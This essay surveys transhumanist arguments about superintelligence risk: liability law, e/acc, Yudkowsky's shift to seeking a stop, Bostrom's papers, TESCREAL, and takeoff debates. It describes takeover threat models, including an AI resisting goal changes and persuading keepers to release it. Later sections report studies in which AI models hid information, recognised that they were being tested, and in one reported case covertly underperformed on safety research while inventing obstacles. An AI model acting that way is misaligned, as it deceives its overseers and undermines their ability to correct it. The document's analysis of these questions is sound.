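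Refraining from a technology can be dangerous too, so the possibility of ruin doesn't by itself settle whether to develop it. Advanced AI might help people stop a pandemic that would otherwise destroy civilisation. A rule against every choice that might end in ruin could therefore forbid both building AI and not building it. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) describes an online debate in January 2026 at which More stressed that everyone alive is dying of ageing and that advanced AI could help. Bostrom has tried to model how long it is worth waiting, given those deaths. Terrible as they are, younger people survive to continue the research, which nobody could do after extinction.

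Steve Fuller takes proactionary thinking further than More does. In a 2015 essay for IEET, he criticises Bostrom for treating existential risk as a threat rather than an opportunity. He thinks a disaster is much more likely to kill a substantial part of humanity than all of it. If so, the survivors could learn from it, but the people who died would not have agreed to take part in the experiment.

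### Liability for a catastrophe

AI developers already work largely under the kind of law that More favours. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan writes that governments do little to regulate the most advanced AI before its release. For now, the main law governing its development is tort law, the common law on compensation for injuries. He offers a qualified defence of negligence, the rule that makes people pay when they fail to take reasonable care.

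To prove negligence, victims need to know what the developer did. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that many AI laboratories disclose too little about their testing and safety measures for outsiders to check their claims or establish liability. They propose documentation like that used in nuclear energy and aviation software. A company that fears lawsuits has little reason to volunteer such records, so even a liability system may need some compulsory disclosure.

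Strict liability removes part of this problem, because the developer has to pay however careful it was. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarises a model law that would apply this rule to the developers of the most advanced AI. The law's full text (Future of Life Institute, 2026) classes the development, training and release of such models as an "abnormally dangerous activity" under the common law. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that its model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. A preference for the common law can therefore produce a demanding rule.

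But even strict liability cannot make a company pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $50 trillion of damage. The expected damage is 1% of $50 trillion, or $500 billion. The company can lose only its own value, so its expected loss is 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion. If a precaution that removed the risk cost $20 billion, society would gain enormously from it, but the shareholders would do better to take the risk. (These numbers are invented too.)

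Insurance could help with moderate disasters, because an insurer charges its premium in advance and can demand safety measures before it covers a company. But insurers have limited funds, and the Future of Life Institute warns that a single AI failure could do more damage than any insurer could absorb. After an extinction, nobody would be left to make a claim, so an insurer that cared only about payouts would have no reason to charge for that risk. A government could impose a charge in advance, but officials would then have to estimate the danger, which is much of the work of the regulator that More wants to avoid.

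Liability could still reduce the risk of extinction indirectly, if the precautions that prevent ordinary accidents also prevent one that would kill everyone. Developers would also die in such a disaster, so they have a reason to be careful even without liability. That reason is weaker than it should be, because a self-interested developer considers only his own death and ignores billions of others, and he may be more optimistic than the people he endangers. Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that liability can be useful but does not resolve his largest concerns, according to openparliament.ca.

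### Effective accelerationism

More's presumption in favour of innovation resembles effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that wants to speed up technological progress, above all in AI. A Twitter user called Beff Jezos introduced it in May 2022, according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. He later turned out to be the physicist Guillaume Verdon.

The movement's founders appeal to thermodynamics. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* quotes them describing life as matter that reorganises itself to extract energy from its surroundings. They aim to follow the "will of the universe" towards larger and smarter civilisations that use ever more energy.

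More criticises this injunction in a 2024 essay, whose summary the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. The problem with the injunction is that a physical tendency gives nobody a reason to promote it. Closed systems also tend towards disorder, but that is no reason to let houses decay. By contrast, More's *True Transhumanism, Part 1* calls transformative technologies desirable "when used wisely", which leaves people to judge which uses are good.

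In the same 2024 essay, More traces e/acc to extropian roots that its founders do not acknowledge, and he finds errors in how they contrast it with transhumanism. They wrote that e/acc, unlike transhumanism, has no particular allegiance to biology. This contrast is strange, because most transhumanists accept that a mind could run on something other than a brain.

Verdon puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at or near zero, according to Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. More also rejects predictions of doom, but he proposes safety measures that he expects to slow AI down. He still concludes that e/acc is "more right than wrong" in the summary that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, and he outlines his own "longevity accelerationism", which puts life extension first. Unlike someone who only follows the will of the universe, someone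 who wants faster AI in order to extend lives has a reason to slow down if the AI endangers those lives.

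## Why some transhumanists want superintelligence stopped

Eliezer Yudkowsky, now the best-known opponent of building superintelligence, was one of its keenest advocates when he joined the extropians' debates in the 1990s. He still shares the movement's hopes for very long lives and greater minds, but he has changed his view of what a superintelligence would do to people.

### Yudkowsky's early case for speed

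In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a message from September 1998, Yudkowsky recalled reading in a library book by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge that history would reach "a kind of singularity", beyond which nobody could extrapolate. He decided on the spot to spend his life on this. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he defined failure as an event that destroyed all intelligent life in the solar system and so prevented the singularity for good. He added that billions of deaths would "probably count as at least a partial failure".

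Max More doubted that a machine with human-level intelligence would quickly become vastly superhuman. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) replied that a program able to understand its own design could improve itself, and that each improvement would help it find the next. If each gain led to another half as large, the gains would add up to only twice the first, but if each were at least as large as the last, the total would grow without limit. Yudkowsky expected a real system to stall for a while below the human level and then rise rapidly past it.

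He took seriously one objection, that any mind might stop improving at about the human level, since nearly all humans have roughly the same intelligence. He answered that people don't wire their own brains, so the human plateau is poor evidence about a machine that can rewrite itself. But he conceded several times that More could be right.

Yudkowsky welcomed the prospect of a sudden jump because he believed that a superintelligence would find out what was right and do it. He reconstructed his 1997 argument for this in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008). Let *p* be the probability that anything is really worth doing. If nothing is, every action has a value of zero, so the expected values are:

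- building superintelligence: *p* × *B* + (1 − *p*) × 0
- not building it: *p* × *N* + (1 − *p*) × 0

*B* and *N* are the values of the two choices if some things do matter. If nothing matters, both choices are worth zero, so the comparison depends only on *B* and *N*, however small *p* is. Philosophers had failed for 2,500 years to work out what matters, and he thought a superintelligence would succeed, which made *B* larger. By this reasoning, if the superintelligence then wiped out humanity, that would have to be the right thing to do.

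Yudkowsky says he doesn't trust his memory of this reasoning, but part of it appears in *Singularity Analysis*. There he gave a "moderate probability" to a superintelligence concluding that all goals have zero value, and wrote that this possibility cancels out of any decision about where to put one's effort.

The calculation has a large gap, because it assumes that a mind that discovered what was right would necessarily act on it. But a chess program could contain a perfect theory of ethics and still only play chess.

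Yudkowsky also had more ordinary reasons to hurry. He feared that someone would develop weapons based on nanotechnology, the engineering of matter atom by atom, before a superintelligence could protect people from them. In early 2001, he told the extropians' mailing list that one of the main moral reasons for the singularity was to stop 150,000 deaths a day.

### His change of mind

Yudkowsky described the first part of the change in the same 2001 message. He had once thought that a superintelligence would be friendly without special effort, but now thought that effort might be necessary. He had also moved his expected date for the singularity from 2025 to 2008. Also in 2001, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he tried to work out the design features that would make an AI benevolent. He still wanted to build one quickly and regarded friendliness as a precaution.

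He dates the decisive change to late 2002. *My Naturalistic Awakening* traces it to a science-fiction story he was trying to write, about a physical effect that forced the future towards a particular outcome without any mind behind it. He compared this effect with natural selection and human intelligence, and saw that all three narrow the future to a small range of possibilities. He called anything that does this an optimisation process. An AI of this kind would have a model that predicts the results of its actions and a rule that scores those results. If its designers changed only the rule, it would steer just as skilfully towards a different outcome.

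On this account, greater capability does not lead a system to choose better goals. When Yudkowsky re-examined his 1997 design, he concluded that it would have killed everyone for no purpose, turning all the matter it could reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he explains why he had missed this for six years. He had always worn a seat belt because he knew he could die, but he had never really believed the future could be lost. He had also judged his project against its rivals, as though being the most careful team were enough. And he had made clever arguments for going ahead without full understanding, though a clever argument for taking a risk doesn't make the risk any smaller. He decided he had to stop and admit that he didn't know how to build a safe AI.

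Yudkowsky wrote these accounts about six years after the events and warns that he is unsure of their order, or even the years. One reader who had been around at the time remembered most of it happening a year earlier. The 2001 message is better evidence for a gradual change than for a single awakening. We learn more from his confession about his own carelessness than about anyone else's project, but the idea of an optimisation process does apply to other people's designs.

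At this point Yudkowsky had decided only that he shouldn't build an AI yet. In the comments under his essay, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, predicted that making an AI friendly would take longer than building a powerful one, so a group that insisted on solving friendliness first would probably lose the race. Yudkowsky replied that he had already seen designs fail on basic problems while their designers worried about who would win. His reply gives a good reason not to launch an unsafe system, but it wouldn't stop a rival from launching one. The international treaty he now proposes would apply to rivals too.

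### Bostrom's two early papers

Nick Bostrom reached a similar view of the danger at about the same time, and drew a different practical conclusion. Bostrom announced a paper on threats to humanity's survival to the extropians' list in May 2001, before presenting it at the Berlin conference where Sandberg spoke on morphological freedom. In the published version, Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorts the possible disasters into four groups:

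- **Bangs:** intelligent life dies out suddenly.
- **Crunches:** humans survive but never become posthuman.
- **Shrieks:** some posthumans arise, but they realise only a sliver of what would have been desirable.
- **Whimpers:** a posthuman civilisation gradually loses nearly everything of value.

Three of the four make sense only to someone who wants a posthuman future. Bostrom notes that if the goal is for people now alive to become posthuman, even a perfectly smooth transition eighty years from now would be a disaster, since nearly all of them would have died by then. He leaves open whether to define the goal that way.

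He ranked a badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the bangs, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. In his example, someone asks the machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the whole solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked. He thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of existential disaster below 25%, but called this a subjective opinion. He also argued that trial and error was useless against such risks.

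Even so, the paper lists superintelligence among the technologies most worth promoting. Bostrom recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect people from them. Superintelligence belonged in both groups, but he thought humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, whereas its help against other threats would be more useful the sooner it came.

The follow-up, Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, contains the example that made the danger famous. A superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips converts first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. (At the online debate in January 2026, Sandberg and Yudkowsky each thought he might have invented the example, Mindplex reports.)

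Bostrom explains that such a machine would resist correction because it would evaluate any change to its goal by the goal it already had. If its goal were no longer to make paperclips, it would make fewer of them, so it would have reason to prevent the change. By the same reasoning, a friendly superintelligence would try to stay friendly. Bostrom limits the argument to systems with a clearly identified top goal, and he advises designers to give a superintelligence such a goal.

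The paper nevertheless ends by recommending that people develop superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can protect people from nanotechnology, whereas if nanotechnology comes first, people have to survive both. Suppose, using invented numbers, that nanotechnology carries a 20% risk of destroying humanity and superintelligence a 30% risk, and that a successful superintelligence would remove the danger from nanotechnology.

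| What happens | Calculation | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence first | 0.3 | 30% |
| Nanotechnology first, superintelligence no safer for the wait | 1 − (0.8 × 0.7) | 44% |
| Nanotechnology first, but the wait cuts the risk from superintelligence to 10% | 1 − (0.8 × 0.9) | 28% |

Bostrom's conclusion follows if waiting makes superintelligence no safer. With these numbers, waiting is better if it lowers the risk from superintelligence below 12.5%. If an early superintelligence would be 95% likely to kill everyone, a much smaller improvement would justify waiting. Cutting that risk to 90% would be enough, because the total risk would then be 92%. Two transhumanists with the same values can therefore disagree about whether to wait, depending on how dangerous they think an early superintelligence would be and how much people could learn in the meantime.

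### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky's estimate of that danger is now close to certainty. He and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out their reasons in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The title leaves out a condition in the book, which is that developers use something like present methods with something like present understanding. The argument has four main steps:

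1. Developers grow AI systems rather than designing them.
2. Training does not fix what a system ends up wanting.
3. Most of the things a superintelligence might want leave no room for people.
4. Humanity does not get a second try.

Steps 1 and 2 are empirical claims about machine learning. Step 3 combines reasoning about goals with an empirical assumption about which goals training produces. Step 4 depends on a forecast of how powerful the first superintelligence would be.

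**Growing AI.** Programmers write the procedure that trains a large language model, but not the billions of numbers that make the model work. The procedure adjusts those numbers slightly, over and over, in whatever direction improves the results. Few experts would dispute this description. According to Mindplex, Yudkowsky now considers Friendly AI a failed project because developers have moved to such "black boxes", whose workings they cannot inspect. This slightly overstates the problem, because researchers can identify some of what happens inside a model, though not well enough to confirm what a very capable one is aiming at.

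**Unintended wants.** "Wanting" here means only that a system reliably steers towards some outcome, whether or not it feels anything. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. Bostrom and Sandberg used contraception to show that people needn't want what evolution favoured. Yudkowsky and Soares take the same kind of fact as a warning that a trained mind may not share the aim of its training.

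Evolution is only one example, and not a close match, because it had no foresight, whereas developers can test a model, notice bad behaviour and train it again. But they can reward only the behaviour they see. A model with the goals its developers intended and a model with the goal of passing their tests may behave identically until the tests stop. Experiments can measure how often today's models pick up unintended goals, but they can't directly show what will happen in a system much cleverer than the people testing it.

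A superintelligence could harm people without hating them, because almost any ambitious goal is easier to reach with more energy and raw material, and people use both. People might also switch the machine off or build a competitor. Yudkowsky and Soares add that keeping people healthy and free is almost never the most efficient way to achieve something else.

This argument is persuasive about the whole range of possible goals, but developers don't pick a goal from that range at random, just as people don't type random letters, even though most possible strings of letters are gibberish. If training on human writing and human approval tends to produce goals close to ours, it matters little how many of all conceivable goals are deadly. Yudkowsky and Soares think that goals close to ours could be just as fatal as distant ones, because a powerful optimiser would take any difference to its extreme.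 Nobody has shown how close to ours an AI's goals would have to be for us to survive.

Developers can experiment on AI systems too weak to overpower humanity. But the first system strong enough to do so would be in a situation that none of its predecessors had faced, and the safety methods would have to work the first time, with no second try. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can no longer reach if a part fails.

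The step assumes that a superintelligence would win. Bostrom made the same assumption in 2003, when he suggested that even a machine confined to exchanging text might persuade its keepers to release it. As preliminary evidence, he cited an experiment in which Yudkowsky played the confined AI. A few conversations between humans are very weak evidence, although a real superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

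The book's conclusion seems stronger than these steps justify. Suppose a reader gives step 1 a probability of 95%, and steps 2, 3 and 4 probabilities of 80%, 70% and 80%, each assuming the earlier steps hold. The chance that all four hold is then about 43%. That is too low to support the title's claim that "everyone dies", but few people would board an aeroplane with a 43% chance of crashing, so the case for stopping could hold even for a reader with considerable doubts about the book.

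### The values behind the warning

People who are not transhumanists can also accept this argument, since most people do not want to die. Yudkowsky's transhumanism determines what he thinks humanity would lose and what he wants the stop to achieve.

He regards transhumanism as ordinary humanism without exceptions. If it is good to pull a six-year-old off a railway track and to cure a sick 45-year-old, he argues, then it is also good to save a 95-year-old or restore a 120-year-old to full health. Anyone who disagrees should be able to say at what age life stops being worth saving. He applies the same reasoning to intelligence, in an argument much like Bostrom and Ord's reversal test, and sees no upper limit to how much life or intelligence is good.

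On this view, a machine that kills everyone takes away far more than the few decades each person now expects, because it also ends any chance of the enhanced lives that transhumanists hope for. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, a page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that they dream of "wonderful transhumanist futures" and would consider it a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds. They want people to take the time to create such minds properly, rather than gamble now or give up for ever. In the meantime, they want people to pursue medical research, narrowly focused AI and ways of preserving the brains of people who die too soon. Yudkowsky was already writing in favour of making humans smarter in December 2002.

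Critics can fairly ask what happens if aligning a superintelligence turns out to be impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares give no date by which researchers will know how to do it, so the stop might become permanent. A permanent stop would be one of Bostrom's crunches, unless people could become posthuman by other means, such as gene therapy or brain implants. A transhumanist who supports an indefinite stop therefore has a strong reason to want those other means to work.

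Yudkowsky and Soares also say that delaying superintelligence would lose no lives, because superintelligence would kill the dying people it was supposed to save. This holds only if disaster is nearly certain. If an early superintelligence had even a 50% chance of going well, some people who could have lived for centuries would die during the wait.

### The TESCREAL critique

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres think that those who want to race towards superintelligence and those who fear it belong to the same movement. They call it TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect superintelligence fairly soon, and cosmists want minds to spread through space. Rationalism here means the community that Yudkowsky founded to improve people's reasoning.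 Effective altruists use evidence to find the best ways of doing good, and longtermists give great weight to the distant future. *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Torres, 2023) presented the idea to general readers, and *First Monday* published their joint paper in April 2024.

According to the introduction to *Eugenics in the Twenty-First Century*, Torres, a former longtermist, traces both AI "boosters and doomers" to this bundle. The extropians' mailing list supports this, since More, Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky all argued there.

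Gebru and Torres also trace the bundle to eugenics. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, summarises their claim that the values behind the pursuit of human-level AI come from that tradition. They describe a first wave of eugenics, which tried to improve populations by controlling who had children, and a second wave, including transhumanism, which relies on genetic engineering and other new technologies. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society.

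Bostrom's *Existential Risks* is more recent evidence than Huxley. It listed "dysgenic" pressures among the possible crunches, meaning that less intellectually gifted people might have more children until humanity became "less brainy but more fertile". Bostrom gave reasons not to worry, including rising IQ scores and the slowness of human evolution, but the worry itself came straight from the older eugenicists.

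Transhumanists usually reply that eugenic governments sterilised people against their will, which morphological freedom forbids. This answers the charge of coercion well. It is a weaker answer to Hall and other disability scholars, who argue on separate grounds that transhumanists rank human lives by their abilities. An idea's origins also can't show whether it is true, so Julian Huxley's beliefs about heredity have no bearing on whether a superintelligence would kill everyone.

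Another reply is that Gebru and Torres mistake shared assumptions for a shared ideology. American Republicans and Democrats would look alike to a medieval peasant, because both believe in elections and equal laws, but they want different governments. Many effective altruists worry about AI and have no interest in becoming posthuman. Globaia, which published a simplified guide to the paper, notes that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views described. With that qualification, the critique works well as a history of who influenced whom, but you can't use it to predict what a particular member of the bundle thinks about a pause.

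Torres objects most strongly to longtermists who would sacrifice people now alive for trillions who might live later. Some longtermist arguments do have this form, including one Bostrom made in 2003 about the value of future lives. Yudkowsky's case for stopping AI doesn't depend on the value of future lives, because he expects superintelligence to kill the people alive when it arrives, which would be enough reason to stop it.

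The critics Gebru and Torres hold policy views surprisingly close to Yudkowsky's. They urge researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks, which engineers can test, instead of machines meant to do everything. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer narrow systems for now. Torres supports a moratorium on AI research and might accept a permanent one, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares would consider it a tragedy if the world never built smarter minds.

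## Why other transhumanists doubt that superintelligence would destroy humanity

On 9 January 2026, Yudkowsky debated online with Max More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, three old friends from the extropians' mailing list, about whether superintelligence would kill everyone. Vita-More's Human+ AI Project, which organised the event, accuses him of relying on weak metaphors and treating speculation as prediction. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), an online summary of the debate, Yudkowsky thought the four differed in their predictions, not their values. Like him, the others want very long lives and greater minds. Between them, they doubt that a machine would suddenly outgrow human control, that its goals would necessarily conflict with human survival, and that people would have no defence.

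### How fast a machine could improve itself

Yudkowsky's claim that humanity gets no second try is most plausible if a machine goes from harmless to unstoppable within days or weeks. People who expect this call it a hard takeoff. The extropians argued about it in September 1998, when Robin Hanson tried to focus their mailing list on Vinge's idea of the singularity.

In the posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), Hanson criticises an illustration that Yudkowsky had published. In it, engineers double the speed of computers about every two years, until computers as able as the engineers take over the work. The computers' first doubling takes two years, but they then think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The times add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, after which the computers would in theory be infinitely fast.

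Hanson replied that history shows no such link between the amount of thinking and the speed of progress. The world's population had tripled since 1930, but the doubling time had not shrunk to match. He also doubted that hiring twice as many chip researchers would halve it. Yudkowsky answered that he had only meant to show how feedback works. He then went much further and forecast that, with a computer as powerful as a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could produce a machine of more than human ability within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later.

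Vinge was less certain. He ranked a very hard takeoff as the most likely outcome and no singularity at all as the second most likely, because he thought programmers might never learn to manage such complex software.

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument on a blog in late 2008, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* collects their posts. "Foom" was their word for a sudden jump in machine intelligence. Hanson (2008) summarised Yudkowsky's case in *AI Go Foom*. A machine can rewrite its own code and redesign its own hardware, which people can't do to their brains, so its intelligence should grow faster than theirs, and whatever grows faster eventually wins. With a large enough advantage, a single computer could go in a few days from less than human intelligence to being able to take over the world.

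Yudkowsky put more weight on the fact that human brains have stayed much the same since the first farmers, even as science has produced better tools and ideas. An AI that redesigned itself would also improve the mind doing the science. He compared ordinary progress to pushing a wheelbarrow at a steady speed, and self-improvement to a wheelbarrow whose speed grows in proportion to the distance it has covered, which makes its progress exponential. A program too weak to improve itself would get nowhere, like a chimpanzee told to rewire its own brain, but he expected one above some threshold of ability to improve rapidly.

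To put the disagreement in a formula, let *I* be the machine's ability and suppose it improves at the rate d*I*/d*t* = *c* × *I*ᵏ, where *c* is a positive constant. The exponent *k* measures how much extra ability helps with further improvement, after allowing for improvements becoming harder to find.

| Value of *k* | What happens to the machine's ability |
|---|---|
| 0 | It rises by the same amount every year |
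| Between 0 and 1 | It speeds up, but less than compound interest does |
| 1 | It grows like compound interest |
| Above 1 | It becomes infinite within a finite time, on paper |

Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had a measurement of *k* in 1998. Yudkowsky's illustration from that year amounts to assuming that *k* is 2. Hanson argued that people make the easiest improvements first, so each later one takes more effort, which would lower *k*.

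Hanson looked for evidence in economic history instead. He took Yudkowsky to believe that changes to the thinking process itself matter most. If so, inventions such as writing and science should have produced the great accelerations in growth. But growth sped up by roughly similar amounts with the first humans, with farming and with industry. Writing appeared at about the same time as farming, yet few people could write, and what they wrote didn't help farmers much.

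Yudkowsky objected that population and output are poor measures of how well a process finds new designs. A new breed of wolf might hunt 20% better while using 10% more energy, and the same territory might then support fewer wolves. Given Yudkowsky's confidence, Hanson reasonably asked what data supported his theory if the historical record didn't. But the record is a weak guide for Hanson too, because farming and industry never involved redesigning brains.

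### More's surge

In the 2002 conversation *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*, More called the change he expected "Singularity as Surge", rather than a wall in history or an explosion. It would be very fast by historical standards but nowhere near infinitely fast, and people could become posthuman in stages and at different times. His best guess for this was around the middle of the century. He pointed out that businesses had used computers for decades before productivity visibly rose in the mid-1990s, because companies first had to reorganise their work. Kurzweil replied that two world wars and the Great Depression had hardly disturbed the underlying trends in technology.

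In his newsletter, *Extropic Thoughts*, More returned to the subject with "Putting Brakes on the Singularity" in June 2025 and "The Non-Singular Singularity" in August. He expects old business methods, conflicting regulations and people's distrust of new technology to slow the effects of AI. Software for sharing sales leads, for example, does little good in a company whose sales staff don't trust one another enough to share them.

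One reader of the August essay doubted that technology was accelerating. US productivity rose by 110% between 1950 and 1985 but by 79% between 1985 and 2020, or roughly 2.1% and 1.7% a year. A reply, apparently from More, agreed that growth had not sped up and added that AI might change this but had so far shown no sign of doing so. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics has since reported that output per hour rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. This is no faster than the average for 1950 to 1985, so the reply has been right about the economy so far.

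His claims about the technology have held up less well. According to Stellar Moments, he told the others in January 2026 that language models were hitting limits, running out of good training data and had done nothing truly novel. If he did put it that strongly, the last claim was out of date within months. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI published the proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture about how little room is needed to turn a needle, which human mathematicians had proved in three dimensions only the year before.

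The constraints More describes would hardly slow mathematics, because a proof needs no factory, customer or licence. They may not slow AI research much either, since it needs expensive chips and long training runs but doesn't have to wait for hospitals and banks to reorganise. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the cognitive labour available from AI models grows more than twentyfold a year, and that even at half the present rate of improvement, AI could overtake all human researchers in its contribution to technological progress. If so, one company could have a superintelligence while the rest of the economy was still learning to use older software.

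In 1998, More argued that a lone superintelligence would still need money, machinery and people's cooperation to change the world. That would slow it down, unless it was good enough at persuasion or hacking to get them quickly. His prediction of how soon AI will transform ordinary life is better supported than his inference from it that people will have time to correct a dangerous system.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel expects a hard takeoff but is still an optimist. He predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, by about 2029. In a 2026 debate, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Shapira asked him how long superintelligence would take after that. Goertzel guessed six to twelve months, and said it would take that long only because a sensible machine might be cautious about altering its own mind. He is optimistic because of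 the goals he expects the machine to have.

### Whether different machines would all turn on people

More had already listed uniqueness among the conditions for an AI catastrophe. In January 2026, he asked why many AIs with different starting points, training and pressures should all become hostile to people. He also asked why they wouldn't accept compromises or stop once a result was good enough.

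According to Stellar Moments, Yudkowsky replied that something with a thousand objectives, none of them friendly to you, will treat you just as something with a single objective would. Bill Gates wants many things, but he isn't going to give you a billion dollars.

This counts against the view that a machine with complex, messy goals must be safer than one whose only goal is to make paperclips. Sandberg leans towards that view because human brains also have unclear and changeable goals. The argument against it doesn't fully answer More, who asked about many machines rather than many goals inside one. To answer him, Yudkowsky needs his earlier point that almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and material. Machines with quite different goals could then compete for the same resources, including the ones that keep people alive.

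Superintelligent machines might still gain more from trading with people than from fighting them. Economists have shown that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. But this doesn't guarantee that the weaker party will earn enough to live on. Horses worked alongside machines for decades, but they were replaced when engines became cheaper than hay. A machine designed to settle for a good enough result might not be safe either, because even if it needed only one factory, it might keep adding defences to be sure of keeping it.

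Having many machines could make people safer or less safe. Suppose there are twenty, and each independently has a 5% chance of caring about people. The chance that at least one cares is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Now suppose that each has a 5% chance of being hostile. The chance that at least one is hostile is also 64%. More's variety therefore helps if one friendly machine can protect everybody, and hurts if one hostile machine can kill everybody. (The numbers are invented, and real systems are unlikely to be independent, since companies train them on similar text with similar methods.)

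The reviewer for Mindplex, who says he is on the pro-AI side, adds that people are black boxes to one another too. He liked Vita-More's remark that the four debaters were good people who had known each other for decades and still weren't aligned. Vita-More wants people to give some weight to the machines' preferences in return. But the debaters are about equally powerful, so none of them needs the others' goodwill to survive, whereas people would need a superintelligence's goodwill if nothing else could restrain it.

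### Goertzel's reply to the book

Goertzel has been having this argument since 2000, when Yudkowsky visited his company to persuade him to slow down. Goertzel later became head of research at the institute Yudkowsky had helped to found. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, published in October 2025, he agrees that nobody can rule out human extinction, but he objects to concluding from this that it will happen.

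Goertzel thinks that Yudkowsky treats intelligence as pure optimisation and so imagines a mind that understands the universe deeply but pursues one stupid aim. He grants that any level of intelligence may in principle be compatible with almost any goal, a claim philosophers call the orthogonality thesis, but says that in practice values and intelligence grow together. He argues that mammals are generally both more intelligent and more caring than reptiles, and that humans extend their compassion further than other mammals do. Developers can already influence the values of language models through training, which he takes as a sign that machines can learn human values.

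The comparison with mammals is weak evidence that intelligence leads to kindness. Mammals care for their young and many live in groups, so their kindness may come from that way of life instead. Octopuses are clever, mostly solitary, and sometimes eat each other. An AI has no young to raise, but it does learn from the writing of humans, who are a social species. That is a better reason for hope, though a system can learn to describe kindness without being kind.

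When Shapira pressed him, Goertzel said he had a reasonably rigorous mathematical argument that an AI which is already compassionate, and has the right design, would probably stay compassionate as it modified itself. He admitted that he had tried and failed to convince himself that an AI which started out nasty would become kind. His optimism therefore depends on developers getting the initial AI right, which Yudkowsky thinks they can't do with present methods. Goertzel doesn't trust those methods much either. He thinks language models lack the structure that a general intelligence needs, so he is building a system called Hyperon with a different design.

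He also has a stake in the outcome. He said he would turn up an imaginary dial that doubled everyone's speed of development, because he expects his own team to succeed first. Any other developer could give the same reason, and most of them would have to be wrong, since only one team can be first.

### How AI systems have behaved

Experiments on current models bear on More's question about whether differently trained systems go wrong in the same way. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, found "covert actions" in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, meaning that the models deliberately withheld or distorted information that mattered to their tasks.

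That is some evidence of convergence, though the three companies use broadly similar methods, and hiding information in an artificial test is very different from attacking people. The researchers then trained two OpenAI models to read and reason about a set of rules against scheming. According to Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment*, covert actions fell about thirtyfold. Some serious failures remained, and the models often realised they were being tested, which may explain part of the improvement.

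In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model was covertly doing worse work on some safety research. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16% of the graded items when the instructions described the work as research on making AI more capable, but only about 10% when they described it as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. Astra's gap grew during reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the problem.

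### Layers of protection

In January, Sandberg took a position between More and Yudkowsky. He accepts that nobody can prove a messy system safe, but thinks several imperfect safeguards together might make it safe enough. Safety engineers call this the Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up.

Suppose that three safeguards each stop 90% of dangerous actions, and that they fail independently. Only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one dangerous action in a thousand, would get past all three, compared with one in ten for a single safeguard. But a system that made a thousand attempts would still have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Independence is also hard to achieve. If all three safeguards are AI models that miss the same dangerous actions, a fourth model of the same kind would add very little protection.

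In Stellar Moments, Sandberg concedes that the "Swiss cheese" of layered defences will eventually fail, and asks whether people can add enough layers in time. He contrasts nuclear weapons, which need control from the top because no market in private defences would stop them, with computer viruses, which antivirus companies and friendly hackers keep roughly in check. He suspects that AI lies somewhere in between. Yudkowsky compares being able to look inside an AI's workings to playing a game against an alien whose mind you have learnt to read, but who is cleverer than you and getting cleverer all the time.

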